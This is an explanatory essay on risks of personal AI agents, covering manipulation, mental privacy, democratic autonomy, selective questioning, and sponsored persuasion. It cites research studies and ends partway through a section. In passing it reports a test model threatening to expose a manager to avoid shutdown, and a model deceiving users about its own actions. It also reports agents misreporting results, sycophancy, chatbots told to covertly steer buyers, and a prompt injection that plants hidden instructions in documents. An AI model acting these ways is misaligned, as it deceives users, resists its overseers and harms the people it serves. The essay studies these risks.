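# Personal AI agents: risks of manipulation, loss of mental privacy and weakened democratic self-government

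## What are personal AI agents, and what could they put at risk?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes steps, such as searching, writing, buying or negotiating, on behalf of a particular person. When people delegate a task to an agent, they also hand over some of the choices made in carrying it out. Someone who asks for a cheap train on Friday, for example, lets the agent decide which train to book, which website to use and what price is low enough. Because the user deals with the world through the agent, it could steer such choices. To do the work well, it also has to learn a lot about its user, including things the user never meant to reveal. And as people give it more of their reading and writing, it may end up doing some of their thinking and speaking as citizens.

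A personal AI agent can act for its user as well as answer questions, because it combines memory, access to accounts and tools, and authority to act. Memory is the least distinctive, since ordinary chatbots now have it too. Axios, in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), reported that ChatGPT would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail. OpenAI launched an agent called Dots in September 2026, and according to the Japanese edition of its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and works around the clock. Users of ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, set its authority themselves by choosing which accounts and files it can use, how often it reports back and which actions need their consent, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.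 An agent that asks before every step is not far from a chatbot, but if it has standing permission to answer email, its user may learn of a decision only after other people have acted on it.

By late 2026 consumer agents had spread well beyond technology circles, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers, according to the Altoona Mirror's *How to best use your new AI agent* (2026). People mostly report using them for errands. In *How I'm Using AI Agents* (2026), Jeremy Caplan describes a week in which his agents booked train tickets, briefed him on overnight email and found a contract he had overlooked. A San Francisco executive coach told CBS News that her agent got back $250 on online purchases she once wouldn't have bothered to return (*How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's examples, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026),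 include watching for flats to rent and noticing that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300, then starting a refund request once the user approves. These accounts come from enthusiasts and a company that sells agents, so they are poor evidence of how often agents get things wrong.

### A public comment on a forest

Political uses are less visible, though *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the UK House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to draft speeches. The paper also contains an example that can be adapted to agents. Suppose a council is consulting the public on a development that would clear a local forest. A resident has no time for the planning file, so she asks her agent to read up on the plan and draft a comment in her name. In the paper's version, the person talks the matter over with a chat assistant. The risk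 is greater when an agent also does the reading, because she may never see the documents.

She could form false beliefs about the site. The agent's summary might describe it as degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species in it, or the other way round. Her values could also give way to someone else's. She might know that the forest matters ecologically, yet come under pressure during the exchange, without noticing, to accept that economic needs override environmental protection. Or her beliefs and values might stay intact, but she might still send a comment that misstates her view because she was in a hurry and the draft was wrong, through error or manipulation.

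Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for this sort of harm in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with the chatbot Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Actions taken on a person's behalf count, so the definition covers agents. It concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so the resident can be harmed even if she could still write a perfectly good comment herself. Losing a skill need not count as harm, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off in this sense. Deferring to another's judgement counts only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that do not fit the person's values. The definition is also neutral about the forest, so an agent that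 pushed the resident into defending the trees against her own considered view would wrong her just as much.

Borrowed values are the hardest of these failures to identify, because people change their minds in conversation all the time and are often right to. If the agent pointed out that the scheme included homes for families on the waiting list, and the resident thought it over and gave that more weight, nothing went wrong. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values, even with good intentions, risks disempowering its user. But their definition doesn't explain how to tell discovery from substitution, which requires looking at how the AI influenced the user.

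### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by offering reasons or information that they can assess. Coercion restricts a person's options, typically with a threat so serious that no one could reasonably expect them to resist it. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often without their noticing. An agent persuades the resident if it shows her a survey of the forest's species, with a link, and manipulates her if it leaves the survey out because it would change her mind. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of coercion from an Anthropic test, in which a model handling a company's email threatened to expose a manager's personal information to prevent its own shutdown.

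Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys the main answers. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and most of the tricks in how software presents choices.

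A second group of views holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. If bypassing means skipping deliberation entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything counts as manipulation, and even most lies don't. But the definition becomes far too broad if it covers any non-rational influence on deliberation, because it then includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Several philosophers have therefore moved to a middle position. Moti Gorin, for instance, takes manipulation to be influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which can happen even while the target is actively reasoning.

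Joel Rudinow's 1978 account counts an attempt to influence someone as manipulation if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. It covers the widest range of ordinary cases, but it leaves unclear why two such different methods should both be called manipulation.

Nagging divides these views. Imagine that the agent reminds the resident every morning that her neighbours need the jobs, and asks whether she is sure she can live with opposing the plan. She knows what the messages are for, so on the hidden-influence account this is not manipulation. Nor does it skip her deliberation, so the strict version of the bypassing view lets it through as well. On Rudinow's account it is manipulation if the messages work by playing on her tendency to feel guilty. The definition of manipulation as getting round or exploiting judgement sides with Rudinow here, and that seems right for agents.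 An agent that never tires and knows its user's soft spots could do a great deal in plain view. The practical consequence is that disclosure can expose a hidden influence but may do little against an open one. (Legal definitions draw the line in other places again.)

Any summary of the planning file has to put something first, and whatever comes first will probably carry extra weight. Some defenders of "nudges" (small, deliberate changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open) argue that because some framing is unavoidable, choosing it on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. So although an agent has to order its material somehow, that does not excuse ordering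 it to get a particular result.

Whether manipulation is always wrong is a separate question. The same survey considers a man who uses a manipulative trick to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave. Most people would forgive him, though many would say he should preferably have helped her honestly. Sarah Buss argues that what makes manipulation wrong has little to do with autonomy, since the manipulated person still makes a choice. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy on a reasonable understanding of the word. The resident's case supports this reply, because she chooses to send the comment but it works against what she cares about.

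### Privacy and freedom of the mind

An agent that reads the resident's email to learn to write as she does may also pick up that she is worried about money, or that her opposition to the plan is wavering. The terms for describing what this puts at risk come from the ethics of brain technology. Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, traces them to work by Boire and Sententia in the early 2000s on "cognitive liberty", the right to control one's own consciousness. In the 2010s the legal scholar Nita Farahany asked how the US Constitution's limits on searches and compelled self-incrimination apply to the contents of a mind. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, quote her warning that there are "no legal protections from having your mind involuntarily read". They propose rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity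 and psychological continuity. The last of these protects a person's identity from being altered by others without consent.

Mental privacy is a person's control over what others learn about their thoughts, feelings, intentions and other states of mind. Ienca and Andorno framed the right to it around brain information that a device records. They knew that interrogators and lie detectors had long tried to get at the mind through speech, behaviour and pulse, but judged those methods too inaccurate to pose the same threat. Personal agents challenge that judgement because they have a large amount of a person's messages and behaviour to draw on. By 2021 Ienca was describing the right as covering mental information whether others obtain it from neural data or infer it from other sources. This wider right is the one that matters for agents, and how much it matters depends on how well they can infer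 a person's state of mind from their words.

The term mental integrity is harder to apply to personal agents. It means the protection of a person's mind against unauthorised and harmful alteration, and in the 2017 paper a violation requires direct access to neural signalling, which no agent that works through text has. Ienca later wrote more loosely of illicit and harmful manipulation of mental activity, and contrasted this with Lavazza's definition, which drops the requirement of harm and protects a person's mastery over their own mental states. A text-based agent could violate mental integrity only under these looser definitions.

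Cognitive liberty is the freedom to govern one's own thinking. In Christoph Bublitz's formulation, which Ienca and Andorno adopt, it includes both a right to alter one's mental states with technology and a right to refuse such technology. If the council accepted comments only through an approved agent, it would infringe the resident's freedom to refuse one. A ban on using agents to prepare comments would infringe her freedom to use them, which could be the greater loss for someone who struggles with planning documents. Most definitions still tie cognitive liberty to brain technology, though Ienca notes a broader one that extends to social media and online manipulation.

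### Epistemic agency and democratic autonomy

Epistemic agency is a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. In *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, Coeckelbergh (2022) argues that democratic politics depends on it. Under some theories of democracy, citizens need only vote every few years, while under others they must deliberate or contest one another's views in public. All of these theories assume that citizens have some control over their political beliefs. A citizen whom a regime has brainwashed can still vote, but she does not govern herself by voting. Democratic autonomy is citizens' ability to form their own political judgements and to govern themselves through those judgements.

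Coeckelbergh's argument is conceptual rather than empirical, and he was writing about social media algorithms and faked videos, not agents. He also grants that philosophers have long disputed how much control anyone has over their beliefs, which matters when comparing the resident's position with and without an agent. Without one, she would probably have relied on a neighbour, a leaflet or a headline instead of studying the planning file. An agent that gave her an accurate summary with the sources attached would leave her with more control over her beliefs than she had before.

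Democratic autonomy can suffer even where epistemic agency is intact. If the resident knows her own mind but the comment misstates it, the council weighs an opinion she does not hold. One such comment hardly matters, but if a popular agent skewed thousands of them in the same direction, it could mislead councillors about what the public thinks.

### Where the influence could come from

An agent can mislead its user without anyone intending it to. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can arise when developers train the system on people's ratings of answers, because people tend to like agreement. A sycophantic agent might infer from the resident's first message that she dislikes property developers and bring her only the evidence against them. Agents can also misreport their own actions. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped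 a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer. A resident relying on such a model might believe that the council had her comment when the agent had never sent it. OpenAI said that its Dots agent would run on a different and better-aligned model.

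Influence that nobody intended could still count as manipulation, or it could only resemble manipulation if manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk proposes that a manipulator influences people without regard for whether the method shows them genuine reasons, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. A system tuned to whatever users rate highly would seem to fit that description, and so might a company that tuned it that way without checking whether it shows users genuine reasons.

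The developer's own interests are a separate source of risk. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse, its free consumer agent, by taking a cut of transactions. This gives the company a reason to want its users to buy, though it does not show that Muse steers anyone. An AI company would earn no commission from a comment about a forest, but it would have a stake in the comment if it hoped to build a data centre there.

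Advertisers and other third parties can reach the user through the material and services that an agent draws on. The builder behind the plan might pay for its brochure to appear at the top of the search results that the agent reads. Attackers can reach the user without permission through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker might add a line of invisible text to one planning objection, instructing every agent that opens the file to describe the site as scrubland. Wang and colleagues cite a 404 Media report of a large-scale prompt injection attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent system, that made agents expose users' private information. In *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that he would love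 the help but does not trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details.

Finally, people can use their agents to manipulate others. Sharma and colleagues found conversations, some longer than a hundred exchanges, in which users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages. Claude wrote the messages word for word, told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and suggested tactics for psychological manipulation. The recipients had not agreed to this and could not change any settings. A campaigner for the forest development could use an agent the same way, to write a different letter to each household.

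Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, point out that a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins, a search service, stored memories and sub-agents from several suppliers. The person supervising the agent may see only the final text, even if the decisive step happened earlier, in a service whose logs belong to someone else. A resident who finds that a comment her agent helped write misstates her view may therefore be unable to tell which component was responsible.

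## At which steps can an agent shape its user's decision?

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find her a flat. The agent asks what she wants, searches the listings, drops most of them and describes the rest. Then it recommends one or books a viewing, asks her to approve the deposit, and reports back. She can check some of these steps much more easily than others, since she can reread the agent's questions but can't assess flats it never showed her.

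### Asking what the user wants

The agent chooses its questions, so it controls which of the tenant's priorities it learns about. For example, she might give quiet a weight of 0.7 and low price 0.3, and two flats might each be scored out of ten on both.

| | Price score | Quiet score | Total for the tenant | Total if her weights were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
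| Flat B | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

Flat B suits her better, scoring 7.1 to flat A's 4.8. But if the agent asks only whether she would like to keep the rent down, she will truthfully say yes, and it will recommend flat A. Neither of them has said anything false, and the recommendation follows from her answer. Someone with the opposite weights would have given the same answer and got the flat that suited them, so no one can tell from a transcript whether the agent served its user well. The tenant can catch the problem only by noticing that the agent hasn't asked about noise, or by mentioning noise herself.

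*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of selective questioning in a September 2026 simulation, using synthetic users whose preferences Li invented. Each case had two products, each scored on three attributes. A language model asked the user one question comparing two attributes, and the user answered honestly. A recommender then chose a product without knowing which one had a sponsor.

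With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of the 40 cases (40%). The share didn't change when Li told the questioning model that the platform would profit from that product but that the model should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these questions gave the synthetic user a worse result in 12 cases and a better one in none.

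The questions caused the harm, not a flaw in the recommender, since a fixed statistical rule given the same kind of answers did about as badly. An auditor could easily miss this. Li had another model judge 20 of the slanted conversations, and it rated every recommendation as consistent with the visible evidence, although in five the synthetic user would have been clearly better off with a different choice. But the judge also marked the key trade-off as missing from all 20, so an auditor who examines the questions as well as the answers can find the problem.

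The simulation shows that selective questioning can work, but not that any shopping service does it. All the product categories followed one template, and the damage appeared only when Li explicitly ordered the slant. (For evidence about real shoppers one has to look to experiments with people, such as the ones on sponsored books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).)

### Searching and dropping options

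Next the agent decides where to look, how many landlords to contact and when to stop. The tenant cannot tell from a shortlist of three flats which ones are missing. She could check by running her own search, but that would mean redoing the work she delegated. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study participant complained about the sources that agents cite: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

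An agent can search badly even if nobody wants it to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, the value customers got, net of price, generally fell, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model and the market, agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. In a rental market like that, a landlord whose software replied in seconds would beat one who had a better flat but replied hours later. The researchers suspect that their market design contributed to the fall in value, and newer models may well search better.

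Agents also drop options based on guesses about what their user would like. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people browse a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts and pick 10 to 15. AI agents then picked the same number from the same catalogue. The researchers measured how distinctive each set was (how far it avoided the most popular items) and how diverse it was (how widely it ranged).

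A generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, made choices that were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, but somewhat more diverse. A personalised agent, which worked from a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices that were 0.7 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own. Its choices covered a similar spread of topics but were slightly narrower psychologically, appealing to a smaller range of tastes. So neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, although the paper's subtitle suggests that agents do.

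Both qualities did fall in the same paper's other study, which used old data from 1,000 Facebook users. An agent chose between pairs of pages that each user already followed. Generic and personalised agents both tended to choose the more popular page, and their choices covered fewer topics, but the effects were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations or less.

The catalogue study also suggests that who makes the choice matters more than how an agent orders the options. Participants saw the catalogue in random order, in an order set by a generic version of ChatGPT, or in a personalised order. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. On these measures, at least, the tenant would lose little by letting an agent sort the listings if she then went through them herself. A pull towards the popular option does little harm when people choose films, but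 it would matter more if agents wrote their users' political opinions.

### Describing the options and choosing one

Once it has a shortlist, the agent describes the flats and recommends one, or acts. If it waits for the tenant, she can check it more easily here than at the earlier steps, because she can open the listings and compare them. She will find it harder to see why the agent chose one flat over another, and the reason may be trivial.

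In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave 17 models two open product pages in an online shop and asked them to add the better product to the cart. Over more than 80,000 trials, they varied the products' prices, ratings and order, and sometimes added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" When price and rating were equal, the added lines shifted the choices of 14 models by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose the product it saw first.

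Cherep and colleagues compared agents with 30 human participants, whom the added lines moved by about 10 points, and concluded that agents are more easily swayed than people. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the participants never saw the pairs with equal prices and ratings, where the lines moved agents most. In the pairs that both groups saw, the lines moved eight models more than they moved people, and nine models less. The gap is clearer for ratings, which barely affected the participants but shifted most models by 30 to 80 points. Still, picking the higher-rated product is reasonable when the user has expressed no preferences.

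Researchers can also measure such influence in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two matched products, added a selling line to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 item. For Claude Sonnet, the same claim offset an increase of less than 2%.

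A best-seller claim carries some information, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to respond to it. But wording alone also had an effect. GPT-4o accepted a price about 22% higher for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 in 10 buyers return, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Changing a percentage to a fraction had no effect. These results come from six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and they vary too much between models to give a general figure for agents. Even so, they mean that a landlord's wording could cost the tenant money without anyone intending it.

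Telling the agent more about herself would help the tenant only up to a point. When Cherep and colleagues gave agents a one-line description of the user, such as being on a tight budget, the agents followed that preference and largely ignored everything else. If the tenant mentions that money is tight, an agent with no stake in the choice might still pick flat A, because it treats a weight of 0.3 as if it were 1. She would probably do better to list all her priorities in order, although the researchers tested only descriptions with one or two.

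### Asking for approval

Agents commonly ask for permission before an important step, such as paying a deposit. In principle, this lets the user catch anything that went wrong earlier. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for challenging and correcting decisions. An approval button gives the tenant power and authority but very little information. If the agent asks whether to pay the deposit on flat A, she can't learn from the request that flat B exists or that the agent never asked about noise.

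Much of the evidence on approval comes from programming, where researchers can tell for certain whether someone has missed an error. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

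The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the check would replace step-by-step approval by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This could well make agents safer, but the check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, so it isn't designed to stop an agent from booking a viewing of the wrong flat.

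People also miss less obvious mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the tests provided. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Programming skill helped people catch faults, but experience with agents did not. Participants spent almost eleven minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and under six on those where they missed it, so checking an agent's work can use up time that people hoped to save by using it.

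Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar problems with everyday errands. They asked twelve employees of a technology company to use a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, though residents pay different prices.

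Showing people more of the agent's work to help them catch errors can backfire. In a follow-up study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, another twelve people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. All these studies were small, but in each of them people accepted wrong answers.

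Approval seems to work better at the start of a task. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, worked out plans with them, watched them and reviewed the results. They settled for efficient rather than perfect checks, for instance by treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. (Dissanayake and colleagues designed the faults they planted to get past this shortcut.) For the tenant, spending five minutes agreeing on what the agent should look for is probably worth more than approving a dozen steps later.

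Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fails because of how developers build agents, not because users are lazy. An agent produces more material than anyone can read, and its user has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. If the tenant wrote down "quiet first, then price" before the conversation began, she could compare the recommendation with her own priorities, and selective questioning would be much harder to hide.

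In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising an agent's actions demands much more attention than evaluating search results. They concede that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. If so, companies will have a reason to leave such features out.

### Reporting back

Finally, the agent reports what it has done. The tenant can usually check the outcome, for example by ringing the landlord to confirm the viewing, but she has to rely on the agent's account for much of how it achieved that outcome. In one of the tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the user believed it, though the cart held only two. OpenAI's scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra model shows that such misreporting can become routine.

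A report can also shape later decisions by what it leaves out. If the tenant never hears about flat B, she may be pleased with flat A and let the agent do more on its own next time. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in training, where developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve.

### How delegation can widen choice

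So far the comparison has been between an agent and a careful person who has plenty of time. But the tenant might have looked only at the first page of listings and rung two landlords, while an agent could ask forty whether the bedroom faces the road. In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, agents could ask businesses directly about details such as parking. When the researchers supplied the three best matches for each request, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Even with ordinary search, the stronger models did better than simply choosing the cheapest business that sold the right items.

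An agent's tendency to take instructions to extremes can also be useful. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their influence. Few people could resist a sales tactic that completely just by deciding to. The generic agent in the catalogue study also made more diverse choices than people did, so someone who keeps choosing the same things might discover more by using one.

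People who check an AI's work can also make it worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or bargain in their place. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did, but players who received them as advice or coaching often changed or ignored them and lost much of the benefit. Players who let the AI bargain for them seemed to do better individually, though the evidence is only suggestive. In a bargaining game, however, the score defines a good result, while whether a flat is good depends on how much the tenant cares about quiet, which the agent can't know unless she tells it or it asks.

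## What happens when an agent also serves a seller?

Suppose the landlord of flat A offers the company behind the tenant's agent $200 if the tenant signs the lease. The tenant wants the flat that suits her best, but the company now has a reason to prefer flat A. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls agents that act in their users' interests "agent advocates" and those that serve the platform "platform agents". The two could look identical to the tenant.

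The company might draw up her shortlist without regard to the landlord's $200, then show a labelled advertisement for flat A underneath, which she can ignore or at least give less weight. Alternatively, the payment might change the shortlist itself, so that the agent puts flat A first, describes it more warmly or asks only the questions that favour it. The advertising is then part of the advice, and she has no unpaid version to compare it with.

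Meta plans to fund its Muse agent by taking a cut of every transaction, which falls somewhere between these arrangements. If all landlords pay the same rate, the company gains when the tenant rents any flat. If some pay a higher rate, it gains by steering her towards their flats.

### How far paid advice can move a choice

The best evidence on how payment can shape an AI's answers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. In January and February 2026, they ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. In total, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers chose a fifth of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so someone unaffected by the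 promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. For some of them, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the rest, the researchers instructed it to steer readers towards the sponsored books. They gave one of these groups no notice of the steering, gave another a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and instructed the chatbot to hide the steering from a third.

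| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

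Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and this worked about equally well with all five models. The experiment didn't compare the chatbots with human booksellers, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot outsells a keen shop assistant. But a company can have a chatbot try to persuade a million customers individually by adding a few lines to a prompt, which it couldn't do as easily with human staff.

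Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them too flatly to be appealing. They were also more likely to choose it when the chatbot tailored the pitch to their tastes. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly whether or not readers went on to choose them. Because the models chose their own tactics, these findings are correlations. Outright false claims were rare, so checking the chatbot's facts would have revealed few of these tactics.

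When told to hide their purpose, the models toned all of it down and became less effective, but they still drew almost twice as many readers to sponsored books as the search engine did.

### Noticing, and what labels add

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Most readers noticed no bias and so scored zero. In the group that got persuasion without notice, only 22.3% reported any steering, but those who did were usually right about the books they named, 80% of which were sponsored.

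With a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Labels may still have had some effect. The researchers planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly ten points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The labelled group also took part two weeks after its comparison group. But even if labels reduced the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by ten points, about half would still have chosen one.

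In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers had a chatbot include personalised advertisements in its answers. Its scores on certain benchmarks fell by only about 2%, so users could not rely on bad answers to reveal the advertising. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this line of research, users often failed to recognise such ads even when the answer disclosed them.

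Labels seem to work better on software than on people. Pouryousef and colleagues also cite experiments, including *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which agents were less likely to pick a product marked "Sponsored". So a label that does little for the tenant might still help her if her agent reads it first. But the effect weakens when the agent is told in its instructions that it works for a booking platform.

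### Were the buyers worse off?

After choosing a book, each reader in the Princeton experiments could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30% to 39% and did not differ significantly between groups. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced genuine conviction.

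That is real evidence against the idea that persuaded readers ended up with rubbish, but weak evidence that they lost nothing, because the test measures only whether they valued the chosen book at more than a dollar. Suppose a reader would have valued an unsponsored novel at $6, but the chatbot talked her into one she values at $3. She would keep either book, so the test doesn't detect her $3 loss. Readers' valuations also reflect the sales pitch. A reader would keep a book if the chatbot had persuaded her that she would love it, and nobody asked readers again after they had read their books.

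The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, so between one in eight and one in six of those who had kept it changed their minds. The drop was just as large among readers who had seen labels all along. They may have been reacting more to learning that they had taken part in a study of manipulation than to anything about the book.

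Random sponsorship probably also limited the damage. The sponsored books came from the same search results as the others, so on average they should have suited the reader about equally well, and she paid nothing for them. The harm was more obvious for writers whose books weren't sponsored, because they lost readers by chance. Sellers in a real market don't pay for promotion at random. Some might pay to reach the customers their product suits, and others because their product wouldn't sell on its merits.

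Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when the promoted option really is worse. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase problems, one harmful option showed signs of being a scam, another exceeded the budget immediately and the third exceeded it later through subscription fees.

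Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some had a neutral agent instructed to serve their interests. Others had an agent that secretly aimed to earn points, with 100 for getting the participant to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version of the agent had the same secret aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

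In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral agent. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3%. Its abstract instead gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, so the gap between them was either 33 or 27 points. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. When describing purchases in their own words, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% when the agent had the list. Adding the list therefore hardly changed how often people switched, but it may have made the manipulation easier to spot.

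Nobody in this study could lose money, and the researchers wrote the participants' opening requests for them. People choosing a fictional fitness tracker with a fictional budget may defer to an agent more readily than they would when spending their own savings. But the researchers also screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to exploit. Even the neutral agent moved many people towards harmful options, so not all the switching came from manipulation. All the agents knew the participants' personality scores, so the study can't show whether that knowledge helped the agents influence them.

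In the book experiments, readers made a real choice, but none of the books was a deliberately bad option. Sabour and colleagues did include such options, but their participants had nothing to lose. An experiment in which participants spend their own money and some sponsored products are plainly worse would give much better evidence about harm.

### How models treat a conflict of interest

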